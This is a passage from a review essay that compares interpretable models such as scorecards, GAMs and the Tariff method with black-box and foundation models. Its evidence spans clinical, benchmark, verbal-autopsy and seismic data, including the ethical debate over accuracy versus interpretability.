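A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues gives broader evidence than two datasets can. It covered 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression on tabular clinical data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning had no advantage in AUC in the review's 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* reports that machine learning did better in the comparisons with a higher risk of bias.

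Machine learning's lead in the weaker studies more likely comes from poor methods that favor flexible models, such as tuning a model on the same patients used to test it, although that article treats the lead as a potential advantage of machine learning. Of the 71 studies in the review, 56 did not report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. The review also did not separate transparent models from black boxes. Under its definitions, as Hu and colleagues describe them, even a logistic regression can count as machine learning if an algorithm chooses its inputs. The result is good evidence that plain logistic regression is often enough for tabular clinical data, but it does not show how much a GAM would add.

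Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is better at reading medical images and text. They think it only matches simpler models on tabular data because hospitals collect noisy measurements of relatively few patients, with a small set of inputs that doctors already know are important. They cite an estimate that a random forest may need over 20 times as many events (such as deaths) per input as logistic regression to give stable results. They conclude that hospitals would gain more from better data than from more complex models. Their article is an opinion piece, but a later study measured the improvement from better data and from more complex models on the same people.

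*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues, 2026) used 25 inputs to predict which of 13,519 men would develop high blood pressure within ten years. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.769 and XGBoost 0.771, and a random forest and a second boosted-tree model did about equally well. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. With only age and body mass index, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.700. Adding three inputs from national health records, which covered diabetes and whether a man's doctor had drawn up a plan to manage a chronic illness, raised it to 0.767.

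Part of that gain may reflect medical care rather than disease. The researchers counted a man as having high blood pressure once he received a first prescription for it, and men who see doctors often have more chances to receive one. Among men who had answered at least three surveys, adding information from the later surveys raised XGBoost's AUC from 0.754 to 0.811. The whole increase came from one input, the men's own reports of high blood pressure during the years in which the researchers were counting new cases. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues recognized that this input leaked the outcome into the model and excluded the result from their main findings.

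Some newer reviews find that machine learning is more accurate. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues cite one on high blood pressure, with a pooled AUC of 0.82 for machine learning and 0.78 for traditional models, but its results varied widely and few of its studies had a low risk of bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports 0.846 for two machine-learning models and 0.775 for four regressions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In stroke care, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) found a mean of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, with machine-learning scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.98. All three reviews average over different models tested on different patients, so they are weak evidence about the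 accuracy gap.

### Scorecards in intensive care

Intensive-care units record much more about each patient, which might give black boxes a larger advantage. Two large public databases allow researchers to test this: MIMIC-III, from a hospital in Boston, and eICU, from many hospitals across the United States. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, used them to test GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm from Rudin's group that builds scorecards in three steps:

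1. It fits a logistic regression with ordinary decimal weights, subject to limits on how many inputs and how many cut-offs the model may use.
2. It searches for other models that meet the same limits and are almost as accurate, so that doctors have a choice.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by a scaling factor m and rounds them to whole numbers, looking for the rounding that loses the least accuracy.

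The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−(points + w₀) / m)), where w₀ is a constant. A larger m makes each point worth less, so whole numbers can approximate the original weights more closely. Analysts can also require that points never fall as a measurement gets worse.

One of the resulting cards predicts death in hospital from 15 inputs, most measured during the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. A patient over 80 gets 13 points for age, while one aged 45 or under gets none. Being on a ventilator adds 9 points. A total of 46 points means a risk of 8.6%, and 67 points means 50%. Zhu and colleagues compared cards of several sizes with scores that hospitals already use. They built the cards from MIMIC-III alone, so the eICU results show how well the cards work in other hospitals.

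| Score | Inputs | MIMIC-III: AUC | eICU: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | Not available | 0.871 |

With 15 inputs, the new card is more accurate than OASIS and SAPS II, and only 0.012 behind APACHE IV, which needs 142. MIMIC-III lacks the diagnostic details that APACHE IV requires. The new card is also much better calibrated than SAPS II, which predicted about twice as many deaths in MIMIC-III as occurred. This is perhaps because intensive care has improved since SAPS II was published in 1993.

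None of these older scores is a modern black box, so beating them doesn't show that the scorecards match one. Zhu and colleagues also trained random forests and boosted trees on MIMIC-III. The random forest had the highest AUC, though its lead was apparently small, since the researchers call the accuracy comparable. It had about a million parameters, while the scorecards had at most 82.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of black box, have not clearly improved on boosted trees for medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, October 2026) compared eight of them with tuned boosted trees on several medical datasets. TabPFN-3, which had the best average on loan defaults, did worse than XGBoost on both intensive-care databases but slightly better on two small datasets.

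| Dataset | Patients | XGBoost: AUC | TabPFN-3: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| MIMIC-III | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.901 |

TabPFN-3 was at a disadvantage on the large databases because Cannistraci and Vogt gave it at most 3,000 patients as examples, while XGBoost trained on about 18,000 from MIMIC-III and 20,000 from eICU. With more examples, TabPFN-3 might have caught up. In their main experiment, they replaced 23 of TabPFN-3's 24 transformer layers with a single linear step. Its AUC fell by only 0.009 on MIMIC-III and 0.001 on eICU, so these predictions seem to depend little on the network's depth. The network still isn't readable, because the complex layers that first process the table remain.

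Cannistraci and Vogt did not test an interpretable model. Zhu and colleagues' scorecards with 15 and 40 inputs have higher AUCs than Cannistraci and Vogt's XGBoost model on the same two databases, but the two teams selected different patients and used different inputs, so this doesn't show that the scorecards would beat XGBoost. Zhu and colleagues' random forest is a better comparison between black-box and interpretable models because it used the same patients as their scorecards.

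### The "lethal prejudice" argument

When the best black box and the best transparent model tie, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the one its staff can read. The ethical dispute is about what to do when the black box is more accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. London argues that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk a less accurate model poses to patients.

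Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accurate predictions help patients only if doctors use them well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, especially when they find the algorithm opaque. A slightly less accurate model that doctors act on could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability may often not conflict. They argue that always putting accuracy first could also be a lethal prejudice, though they don't reject black boxes altogether.

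This reply depends on doctors finding transparent models easier to understand, but Bell and colleagues found no such advantage among school staff and real-estate workers. The public may also agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The pneumonia case supports a different reply, which is that doctors can catch dangerous errors in a model they can read before anyone is harmed. It also weakens the comparison with aspirin. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. A test score measures how well a model predicts outcomes for patients whose treatment did not depend on it. It can't show what would happen if doctors followed the model's advice. A clinical trial of the model could, and the researchers in the 1990s had planned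 one. But if a neural network had contained another error like the asthma effect, the trial might have revealed it only after patients had died.

Defenders of accuracy can answer that reading a model reveals only the errors doctors recognize, and that analysts can often correct a known error in a black box too. They can also object that logistic regression, the readable model chosen in the 1990s, was much worse than the networks at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. It scored 0.77 on the dataset where the networks scored 0.86, and a hospital relying on it would probably have sent home more people who needed a bed. Better transparent models are available today, but Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for that dataset, so it is unclear how much accuracy a hospital would still have to give up.

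## Prediction from tables across many datasets

Results on loans, arrests and hospital stays may not carry over to other subjects, so researchers also run the same methods on dozens of public tabular datasets. The latest comparisons include models that did not exist in 2019, when Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned the models with an extensive search and cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This finding is limited, because a GAM can match the best black box on many tables and still be less accurate on a particular one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls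 the study strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but criticizes comparisons in this field for often averaging over datasets without examining how results vary with the data. The study also predates the tabular foundation models that now predict best.

### The TabArena standings

TabArena, a public benchmark that Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, keeps adding new models. It has 51 datasets, 38 for classification (predicting a category) and 13 for regression (predicting a number). Most have fewer than 10,000 rows. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for October 2026, which rank 99 entries by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method gains points by beating others on a dataset, and the rating of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000.

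The table below shows a few of the entries. Those for XGBoost, the EBM and the linear models are the "tuned and ensembled" versions, which combine the predictions of several models from a search over many settings. The foundation models ran with default settings.

| Method | Type | All datasets | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | Black box | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
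| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | Black box | 1,626 | 1,626 | 1,807 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | Transparent | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Transparent | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

A difference of d points between two methods converts to an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

XGBoost leads the EBM by 105 points overall, so it should be more accurate on about 65% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points, which corresponds to about 98% of datasets. XGBoost's lead is only 63 points in classification, or 59% of datasets, and the error bars on the two ratings overlap. In regression its lead is 294 points, or 84%. Linear regression does far worse than either XGBoost or the EBM, at 435.

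The EBM trails in classification partly because it gains less from tuning and ensembling than XGBoost does. With default settings, it scores slightly higher than XGBoost, 1,245 to 1,225. Ensembling can also make an EBM harder to read. Averaging the log-odds of several EBMs still gives a sum of plots, but averaging their probabilities does not. A single tuned EBM avoids this problem and scores 1,220 overall.

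The foundation models owe their lead to training on artificial data. Developers generate millions of tables from random networks of causes and effects, then train one large neural network to predict the missing outcomes. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose outcomes can't be learned from the inputs, and they warn that their model may therefore do less well on real data with a weak signal and a lot of noise. Many of the tables that lenders and courts use are like this, so a high average rank on TabArena may overstate how much such a model would help them.

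### How large the gaps are

A win rate doesn't show how much better the winner was. Suppose one model's AUC is 0.001 higher than another's on 49 of 50 datasets and lower on the last. Its win rate is 98%, the same as Kumo-Tabular's expected rate against the EBM, but few users would notice the difference in AUC.

TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", which compares each method with whichever entry did best on the same dataset:

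improvability = 100% × (method's error − lowest error) / method's error

For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 − AUC. For a numerical outcome, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of the model's mistakes. The next table gives each method's average improvability and shows what that means on two imaginary datasets, one where the best AUC is 0.900 and one where the lowest RMSE is 100.

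| Method | Classification: improvability | AUC if the best is 0.900 | Regression: improvability | RMSE if the lowest is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 5.7% | 0.894 | 0.7% | 101 |
| TabPFN-3 | 14.0% | 0.884 | 4.9% | 105 |
| XGBoost | 20.1% | 0.875 | 11.1% | 112 |
| EBM | 22.1% | 0.872 | 16.4% | 120 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 32.1% | 0.853 | 38.7% | 163 |

On the first imaginary dataset, the EBM is nearly tied with XGBoost, trailing it by 0.003, and is about 0.02 behind Kumo-Tabular. A difference of 0.02 could matter to a lender with a million customers. On the second dataset, the EBM's error is about 6% larger than XGBoost's and 19% larger than Kumo-Tabular's. These conversions are rough because they apply an average to a single case. Improvability can also exaggerate small differences. If the best AUC is 0.999, a model with an AUC of 0.998 has an improvability of 50%.

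Scores on individual datasets show where transparent models gain and lose accuracy. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several kinds of GAM on six public tabular datasets, mostly with default settings. Lower RMSE is better.

| Model | House prices: RMSE | Bike rentals: RMSE | Wine quality: RMSE | Titanic survival: AUC | Adult income: AUC | Diabetes: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
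| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairwise terms | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

On the three classification tasks, even logistic regression is within about 0.02 of the full EBM. On bike rentals, replacing straight lines with curves cuts the error by 30%, and adding pairwise terms then halves it. Koike attributes this to strong interactions in the data. For example, the hour probably affects rentals differently on workdays than at weekends, and one curve for the hour plus one for the day can't represent that.

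This suggests that the EBM has a larger deficit in regression because a standard EBM has no terms for interactions among three or more inputs, which boosted trees and foundation models can use. The metrics may also contribute. A model that misses an interaction may still rank most cases correctly and keep a high AUC, while any error in the predicted amount raises RMSE. Neither explanation is tested directly here.

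The EBM also gives up some readability for its accuracy. Koike argues that its heat maps often have such sharp local jumps that an expert can't check them against what is known about the subject. His alternative, BAM, adds up 15 smooth hills and valleys, each a function of at most two inputs. Its error on bike rentals is 66.0, much lower than that of the EBM with curves only, but it is less accurate than the full EBM on five of the six tables. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* that different algorithms for fitting GAMs can produce contradictory curves from the same data, so a GAM's curves may not be a reliable account of the world even though a reader can see exactly what the model does.

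### New groups, later dates and very large tables

Benchmarks usually divide a table into training and test rows at random. In practice, a model often has to work in a hospital or a year that is missing from its training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to test this. It contains 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128 examined, with up to a million training rows each.

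The choice of split depends on how the model will be used. An investigator searching old transactions for fraud can use a random split, because the cases to be checked come from the same period as the known ones. A bank that wants to block new fraud needs a temporal split, where every test row is later than the training rows. A grouped split puts all the rows from one source, such as a hospital or customer, in either the training set or the test set.

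Purucker and colleagues compared 11 models. The three foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, and they were competitive on temporal splits with up to 100,000 training rows. On grouped data and very large tables, tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks were more accurate. The result for large tables is partly due to the researchers not running two of the three foundation models on more than 100,000 training rows and giving them the score of a default random forest instead.

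Newer foundation models have since taken the overall lead. In the October 2026 standings Cheng and colleagues report, Kumo-Tabular ranks first of 41 entries with 1,429 points. The ratings fix a default XGBoost model at 1,000, so they aren't comparable with TabArena's. The best conventional method, a tuned and ensembled neural network called RealMLP, is twelfth with 1,225. Tuned XGBoost has 1,113 points and LightGBM 1,150, ahead of several foundation models. The standings combine all three kinds of split, so they don't show whether the newest models have caught up on grouped data.

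The black boxes' advantage is smaller here than on TabArena. Kumo-Tabular's expected win rate against tuned XGBoost falls from 97% to 86%, and XGBoost's against linear models falls from 89% to 76%. The two benchmarks rate different sets of methods, which affects the comparison, but we would expect a drop if some of the patterns complex models find don't hold for new groups or later years.

BeyondArena includes no EBM, scorecard or other GAM, so its only transparent models are linear ones. This omission matters because transparent models are often meant for use in new places. Zhu and colleagues' intensive-care scorecards worked well in other hospitals, but one example can't show whether GAMs in general hold up better or worse than black boxes.

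### Moving a foundation model's knowledge into a GAM

If a foundation model finds patterns that a GAM misses, an analyst could try to transfer them to the GAM, which researchers call distillation. FICO's scorecards trained on a tree ensemble's scores are one example of distillation.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, transfer only a list of interactions. Their method, TabDistill, has four steps:

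1. It fits TabPFN, a foundation model, to the table.
2. For each row, it hides different combinations of inputs and records how the prediction changes. From this it works out which groups of two or three inputs have a joint effect.
3. It counts how often each group turns up across the rows and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. It fits an EBM to the real outcomes, with those groups as its interaction terms.

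The final model contains no part of TabPFN, so its terms account for the whole prediction. Jia and colleagues ranked the method among nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. Its average rank on the regression tasks was 3.5, against 4.6 for the greedy search that EBMs normally use. On the classification tasks, the average ranks were 3.1 and 3.8.

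They then compared whole models on one collection of regression datasets. TabPFN had the best average rank, at 1.6, followed by the EBM with four of the chosen interactions at 2.3, XGBoost at 3.3 and linear regression at 4.3. On TabArena, XGBoost ranks above the EBM. The difference may be due to dataset size, since boosted trees overfit more easily when there are few rows, and to TabArena's thorough tuning of XGBoost. Average ranks, like win rates, don't measure how far apart the models are, so the size of the remaining gap to TabPFN is unclear. Interactions between three inputs are also harder to read, because they don't fit in a single heat map.

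Copying a foundation model's predictions is riskier on small tables. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) describes a kidney disease dataset with 400 rows and three possible diagnoses. The foundation model's AUC was 0.985, but a LightGBM model trained to imitate it reached only 0.749. The LightGBM model was also a black box, used for its speed. A GAM is less flexible and might not do better.

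Another approach is to make the foundation model itself easier to inspect. GAMformer, from 2024, is a foundation model whose output is a set of GAM curves for the new table. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, change only the last step of a foundation model, so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

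ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−γ × distance²)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of training row i, "distance" is how far apart the network places that row and the new one, and γ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A loan officer could look up the past borrowers who counted most towards a decision. The researchers also measure how many past cases effectively share the weight, because a prediction based on ten is easier to check than one based on thousands. On 55 datasets, their models were about as accurate as other foundation models.

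This makes the averaging transparent, but a large network still computes the distances that determine which borrowers count as similar, and the officer can't follow how. Only the final step is readable, so the model is still a black box.

### Explaining the black box instead

When a black box is more accurate, an organization can also keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that this often works well. They tested explanations by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from them. For SHAP, they averaged each input's contributions at different values to get one curve per input, then added the curves without further fitting.

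The study covers 13 public datasets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The average AUCs on the classification tasks were as follows.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves, no interactions | 0.900 |
| Sum of the black box's SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
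| Sum of curves from LIME, another post-hoc method | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The black box is 0.017 more accurate than the GAM, and its SHAP curves contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM does. An organization could therefore keep the extra accuracy and lose little of the information a GAM would provide.

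However, stronger GAMs were available. The one tested had no pairwise terms. Such terms greatly reduced the EBM's error on bike rentals, and they might have closed some of the 0.017 gap. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge Rudin's more basic objection, that a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. In their results, the SHAP curves had an R² of only 0.80 when compared with the black boxes' predictions instead of the true outcomes, so the curves missed about a fifth of the variation in those predictions.

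In reply, they offer a proof about partial dependence curves, a simpler kind of explanation. The curve for an input, c_j, shows how the model's average prediction changes when that input is set to each possible value and the others stay as they are. Adding these curves to the overall average gives a summary of the black box f:

f_add(x) = E[f(X)] + Σ c_j(x_j)

If the inputs are independent of each other, no other sum of one-input curves is closer to f in squared error. The summary's error then comes entirely from interactions, which a GAM without pairwise terms would also miss.

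Inputs in real tables are rarely independent. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that this usually does little harm, but in artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, the summary had an R² of only 0.54 for neural networks. They also left out one real dataset because the curves failed so badly for one black box that the result would have dominated the averages.

Even where the proof applies, it doesn't fully answer the objection. The curves of a GAM without interaction terms show everything the model does. A black box also uses interactions, which probably account for much of its extra accuracy, so its curves omit the part of the model that justified choosing it. SHAP values for one person do include interactions, but they divide each interaction's effect among the inputs involved. A refused applicant could learn that a large debt counted against them without learning that it did so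 only because their credit history was short.

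## Naming a cause of death or the source of a tremor

In closed-list prediction tasks, a model picks the cause of a past event from a fixed list of known causes, and there are labelled examples of each. Public health researchers face such a task when they use an interview with relatives to work out what someone died of, and seismologists do when they decide whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. In both fields, experts had described the signs of each cause long before anyone fitted a model.

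### Causes of death from interviews

In low-income countries, authorities register fewer than half of all deaths and record a cause for only 8% of those, according to *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025). Verbal autopsies help fill the gap. An interviewer asks a relative or carer a fixed set of questions about the dead person's symptoms and writes down that person's own account of the illness. Traditionally, doctors then read the interview and name a cause, which can be slow. The results of one large set of interviews, collected in India between 2001 and 2003, were not published until 2010 because doctors had to read the interviews first.

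The Tariff method replaces the doctor with addition. James, Flaxman and Murray (2011), in *Performance of the Tariff Method*, describe four steps:

1. For each cause and symptom, find the share of training deaths from that cause in which relatives reported the symptom.
2. Convert the share into a tariff, rounded to the nearest 0.5: tariff = (share for this cause − median share across causes) / interquartile range across causes. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the shares.
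3. For a new death, add up each cause's tariffs for the symptoms that relatives reported, using only the 40 items with the top tariffs for that cause.
4. Rank each total against the totals that the training deaths received for the same cause, and choose the cause with the best rank.

A tariff is high when a symptom is common with one cause and rare with others. Relatives reported convulsions in about half of deaths from high blood pressure in pregnancy, and an ulcer oozing pus in about half of deaths from diabetes with skin infection. Convulsions have a tariff of 7, lower than the ulcer's 25, because they also occur with other causes.

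Here is an invented death scored with some of the published tariffs for two causes.

| Item | Reported | Tariff for esophageal cancer | Tariff for heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump in the neck | Yes | 8.5 | −1 |
| Pain in the left arm | Yes | 1 | 4.5 |
| The word "cancer" in the written text | No | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for this death | | 9.5 | 3.5 |

If 20 of 1,000 training deaths had a higher total for esophageal cancer and 90 had a higher total for heart attack, the method would choose esophageal cancer. If only 10 had a higher total for heart attack, it would choose heart attack despite the lower total. The ranking step corrects for some causes having higher tariffs than others overall.

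Tariff works like a separate scorecard for each cause. With 34 causes there are up to 1,360 tariffs, so few people would read them all, but anyone with a spreadsheet can check how the method reached one decision. It also learns from what relatives say, which can differ from the textbook symptoms. For example, among households where someone had died in a road accident, 58% reported that the person had a fever.

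Two other widely used methods, InterVA and InSilicoVA, work with probabilities. InterVA applies Bayes' theorem:

P(cause | symptoms) ∝ P(cause) × P(symptom 1 | cause) × P(symptom 2 | cause) × …

Panels of doctors estimate the probability of each symptom given each cause. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that symptoms are independent once the cause is known, which is often wrong because symptoms such as a cough and difficulty breathing tend to occur together. InSilicoVA extends this approach with a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each answer is. Analysts can fit its symptom probabilities to local data.

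### Tariff, a random forest and physicians

The Population Health Metrics Research Consortium collected interviews about deaths whose cause was already known from strict clinical criteria, such as laboratory tests or X-rays. Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2014), in *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death*, used 12,535 of these deaths, from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. The possible causes were 34 for adults, 21 for children, and five for newborns, with stillbirth as an additional category.

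They split the data into training and test sets 500 times, each time with a different mix of causes of death. The mix matters because a method that recognizes road accidents well looks better when the test set contains many of them. *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment methods* (Murray, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) showed with simulations that an inferior method can appear to outperform a better one for this reason alone.

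The study used two main scores. Chance-corrected concordance measures how often a method names the right cause for an individual. For one cause, with N causes on the list, it is

(share of that cause's deaths correctly identified − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

With 34 causes, guessing finds about 3% of the deaths from each cause and scores zero. A method that finds 52% scores about 50.5%.

Cause-fraction accuracy measures how well a method estimates the share of deaths due to each cause in a population:

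1 − (sum of absolute errors in the shares) / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

Suppose three causes account for 50%, 30% and 20% of deaths, and a method estimates 40%, 30% and 30%. The errors sum to 0.2 and the largest possible sum is 1.6, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.2/1.6 = 0.875. Individual mistakes can cancel out, so labeling ten malaria deaths as pneumonia and ten pneumonia deaths as malaria doesn't lower the score. Even random guessing scores about 0.63 on average.

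| Method | Adults: concordance | Adults: cause-fraction accuracy | Children: concordance | Children: cause-fraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 50.5% | 0.770 | 52.5% | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 49.2% | 0.769 | 50.2% | 0.739 |
| Simplified Symptom Pattern | 54.1% | 0.764 | 52.1% | 0.768 |
| Physicians | 42.2% | 0.680 | 44.5% | 0.678 |
| InterVA-4 | 23.8% | 0.625 | 30.3% | 0.520 |

Tariff matches the random forest on adults and beats it on children. For individual adults, it trails Simplified Symptom Pattern by 3.6 points. That method is Bayesian and more complicated, and it allows for symptoms occurring together. Murray and colleagues recommend Tariff for routine use, partly because health workers can follow it.

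The tie with the random forest is weaker evidence because the forest took tariff scores as its inputs. It suggests that a flexible model could predict little better from those scores than Tariff's own rule did, but a forest trained on the raw answers might have done better. The study also included no boosted trees or neural networks, and several of its authors had developed Tariff.

The physicians also had a disadvantage, because Tariff and the forest learned from thousands of labelled deaths at the same six sites, while the physicians relied on their training and experience. In the 2011 test, an earlier version of Tariff did about as well as the physicians on adults, at 44.5% versus 44.6%.

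Relatives' knowledge of earlier medical care affected concordance more than the choice between Tariff and the forest did. Without information such as a past diagnosis, Tariff's concordance for adults fell to 37.8% and the forest's to 37.2%.

### Boosted trees and language models

A later comparison, *Leveraging Language Models and Machine Learning in Verbal Autopsy Analysis* (Chu, 2025), found a large gap between a simple model and a black box. Chu trained models on 3,999 adult deaths in South Africa and tested them on another 1,000, with the causes divided into 18 groups. The models used the answers to the fixed questions, the relatives' narratives, or both.

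| Model | Information used | Accuracy | Cause-fraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSilicoVA | Questions | 0.470 | 0.819 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Questions | 0.665 | 0.899 |
| Average of all question models | Questions | 0.673 | 0.907 |
| BioClinicalBERT (language model) | Narrative | 0.646 | 0.937 |
| Average of all models | Both | 0.695 | 0.923 |

On the same questions, boosted trees are almost 20 points more accurate than InSilicoVA, even though Chu fitted InSilicoVA's symptom probabilities to the local data. A fixed list of causes and symptoms therefore doesn't guarantee that a simple model will match a black box. Chu did not test Tariff, so the gap between boosted trees and the best transparent method could be smaller.

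The table also separates the benefit of narratives from the benefit of a better model. Models using narratives alone beat InSilicoVA but not boosted trees. Adding narrative models to the average of question models raised accuracy by about two points, a modest gain for a test of 1,000 deaths. Narratives helped most with cancers, diabetes and cirrhosis, perhaps because a relative can describe the order of events and past treatment, while the questions mostly record which symptoms occurred and for how long.

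General-purpose language models need no training on labelled interviews. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 both the answers and the narratives for 11,978 of the consortium's deaths. They compared it with models trained on five of the six sites and tested on the sixth. GPT-5 named the right cause for 48.6% of adults, and they reported that it led the trained models by 5–10%. GPT-5's cause-fraction accuracy was 0.73, or 0.77 after adjustment on the training data, compared with 0.71 for LCVA, a Bayesian model.

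These figures don't show whether GPT-5 beats Tariff. LAVA did not include Tariff, whose earlier scores come from tests on sites it had trained on. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 49.4% on narratives under 250 characters to 63.2% on those over 1,000. But narrative length varied by site, from an average of 12 words for adults in Dar es Salaam to 175 in Bohol, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the increase.

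The largest reported lead for language models comes from Sierra Leone. On 6,939 deaths, Wen and colleagues found a chance-corrected concordance of 0.71 for GPT-5, 0.61 for GPT-4, and 0.44 for both InSilicoVA and InterVA-5. The GPT models used the narratives and the other two used the answers to the questions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the lead came from the text. Doctors, who normally focus on the narrative, also assigned the reference causes of death, and the researchers kept only the cases in which two doctors had agreed at the outset. The scores therefore measure how well a model reproduces doctors' judgments on fairly clear cases.

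Tissue samples provide a more independent check. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers the deaths of 862 children from six African countries. Expert panels had determined each cause of death from needle samples of the organs, clinical records and the interview. Of 130 malaria deaths, GPT-4o identified 46%, InSilicoVA 30% and InterVA-5 23%. Across all causes, concordance was only 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for each of the others.

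In this study, the researchers gave GPT-4o text built from the questionnaire instead of real narratives, and added any positive test results for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. Its lead therefore can't come from relatives' own words, though the test results may have helped. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did in Sierra Leone.

Narratives seem to give models a small advantage. Most of the language models' lead over InterVA and InSilicoVA could come from using the same information better, as boosted trees also do.

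### Explosions and earthquakes

Seismologists have an even simpler transparent model, with one input. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces P waves, the compression waves that reach a seismometer first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong S waves, which arrive later and shake the ground from side to side. The model's input is the ratio of P to S amplitude, which tends to be higher for an explosion.

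To compute the ratio, an analyst predicts when the P and S waves will arrive, cuts out those parts of the recording, filters them to a chosen frequency range, and divides the P amplitude by the S amplitude. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024) uses frequencies from 10 to 18 cycles per second and recordings of ground motion in three directions from all stations. If the P amplitude is 6 units and the S amplitude is 3, the ratio is 2. With an invented cut-off of 1, the analyst would call the event an explosion.

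A neural network can instead take the whole recording and learn its own features. It could use differences that the ratio leaves out, such as how the shaking dies away. But it could also learn features that only help in one region, such as the way a local quarry sets off its charges.

The ratio should carry over to new regions better, because the physics of explosions and earthquakes is the same everywhere. It still needs local adjustment, because rock weakens P and S waves by different amounts, so the same explosion can produce different ratios in different places. Wave speeds vary too. The 2024 study therefore uses separate settings and a separate wave-speed model for each region.

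This is a reason to expect the ratio to work well in new regions, but it doesn't show how well. A direct test would be to train a network and set the ratio's cut-off in some regions, then score both in another, as Chen and colleagues did with the verbal autopsy sites. Seismologists also try to combine the benefits of both methods, as in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022).

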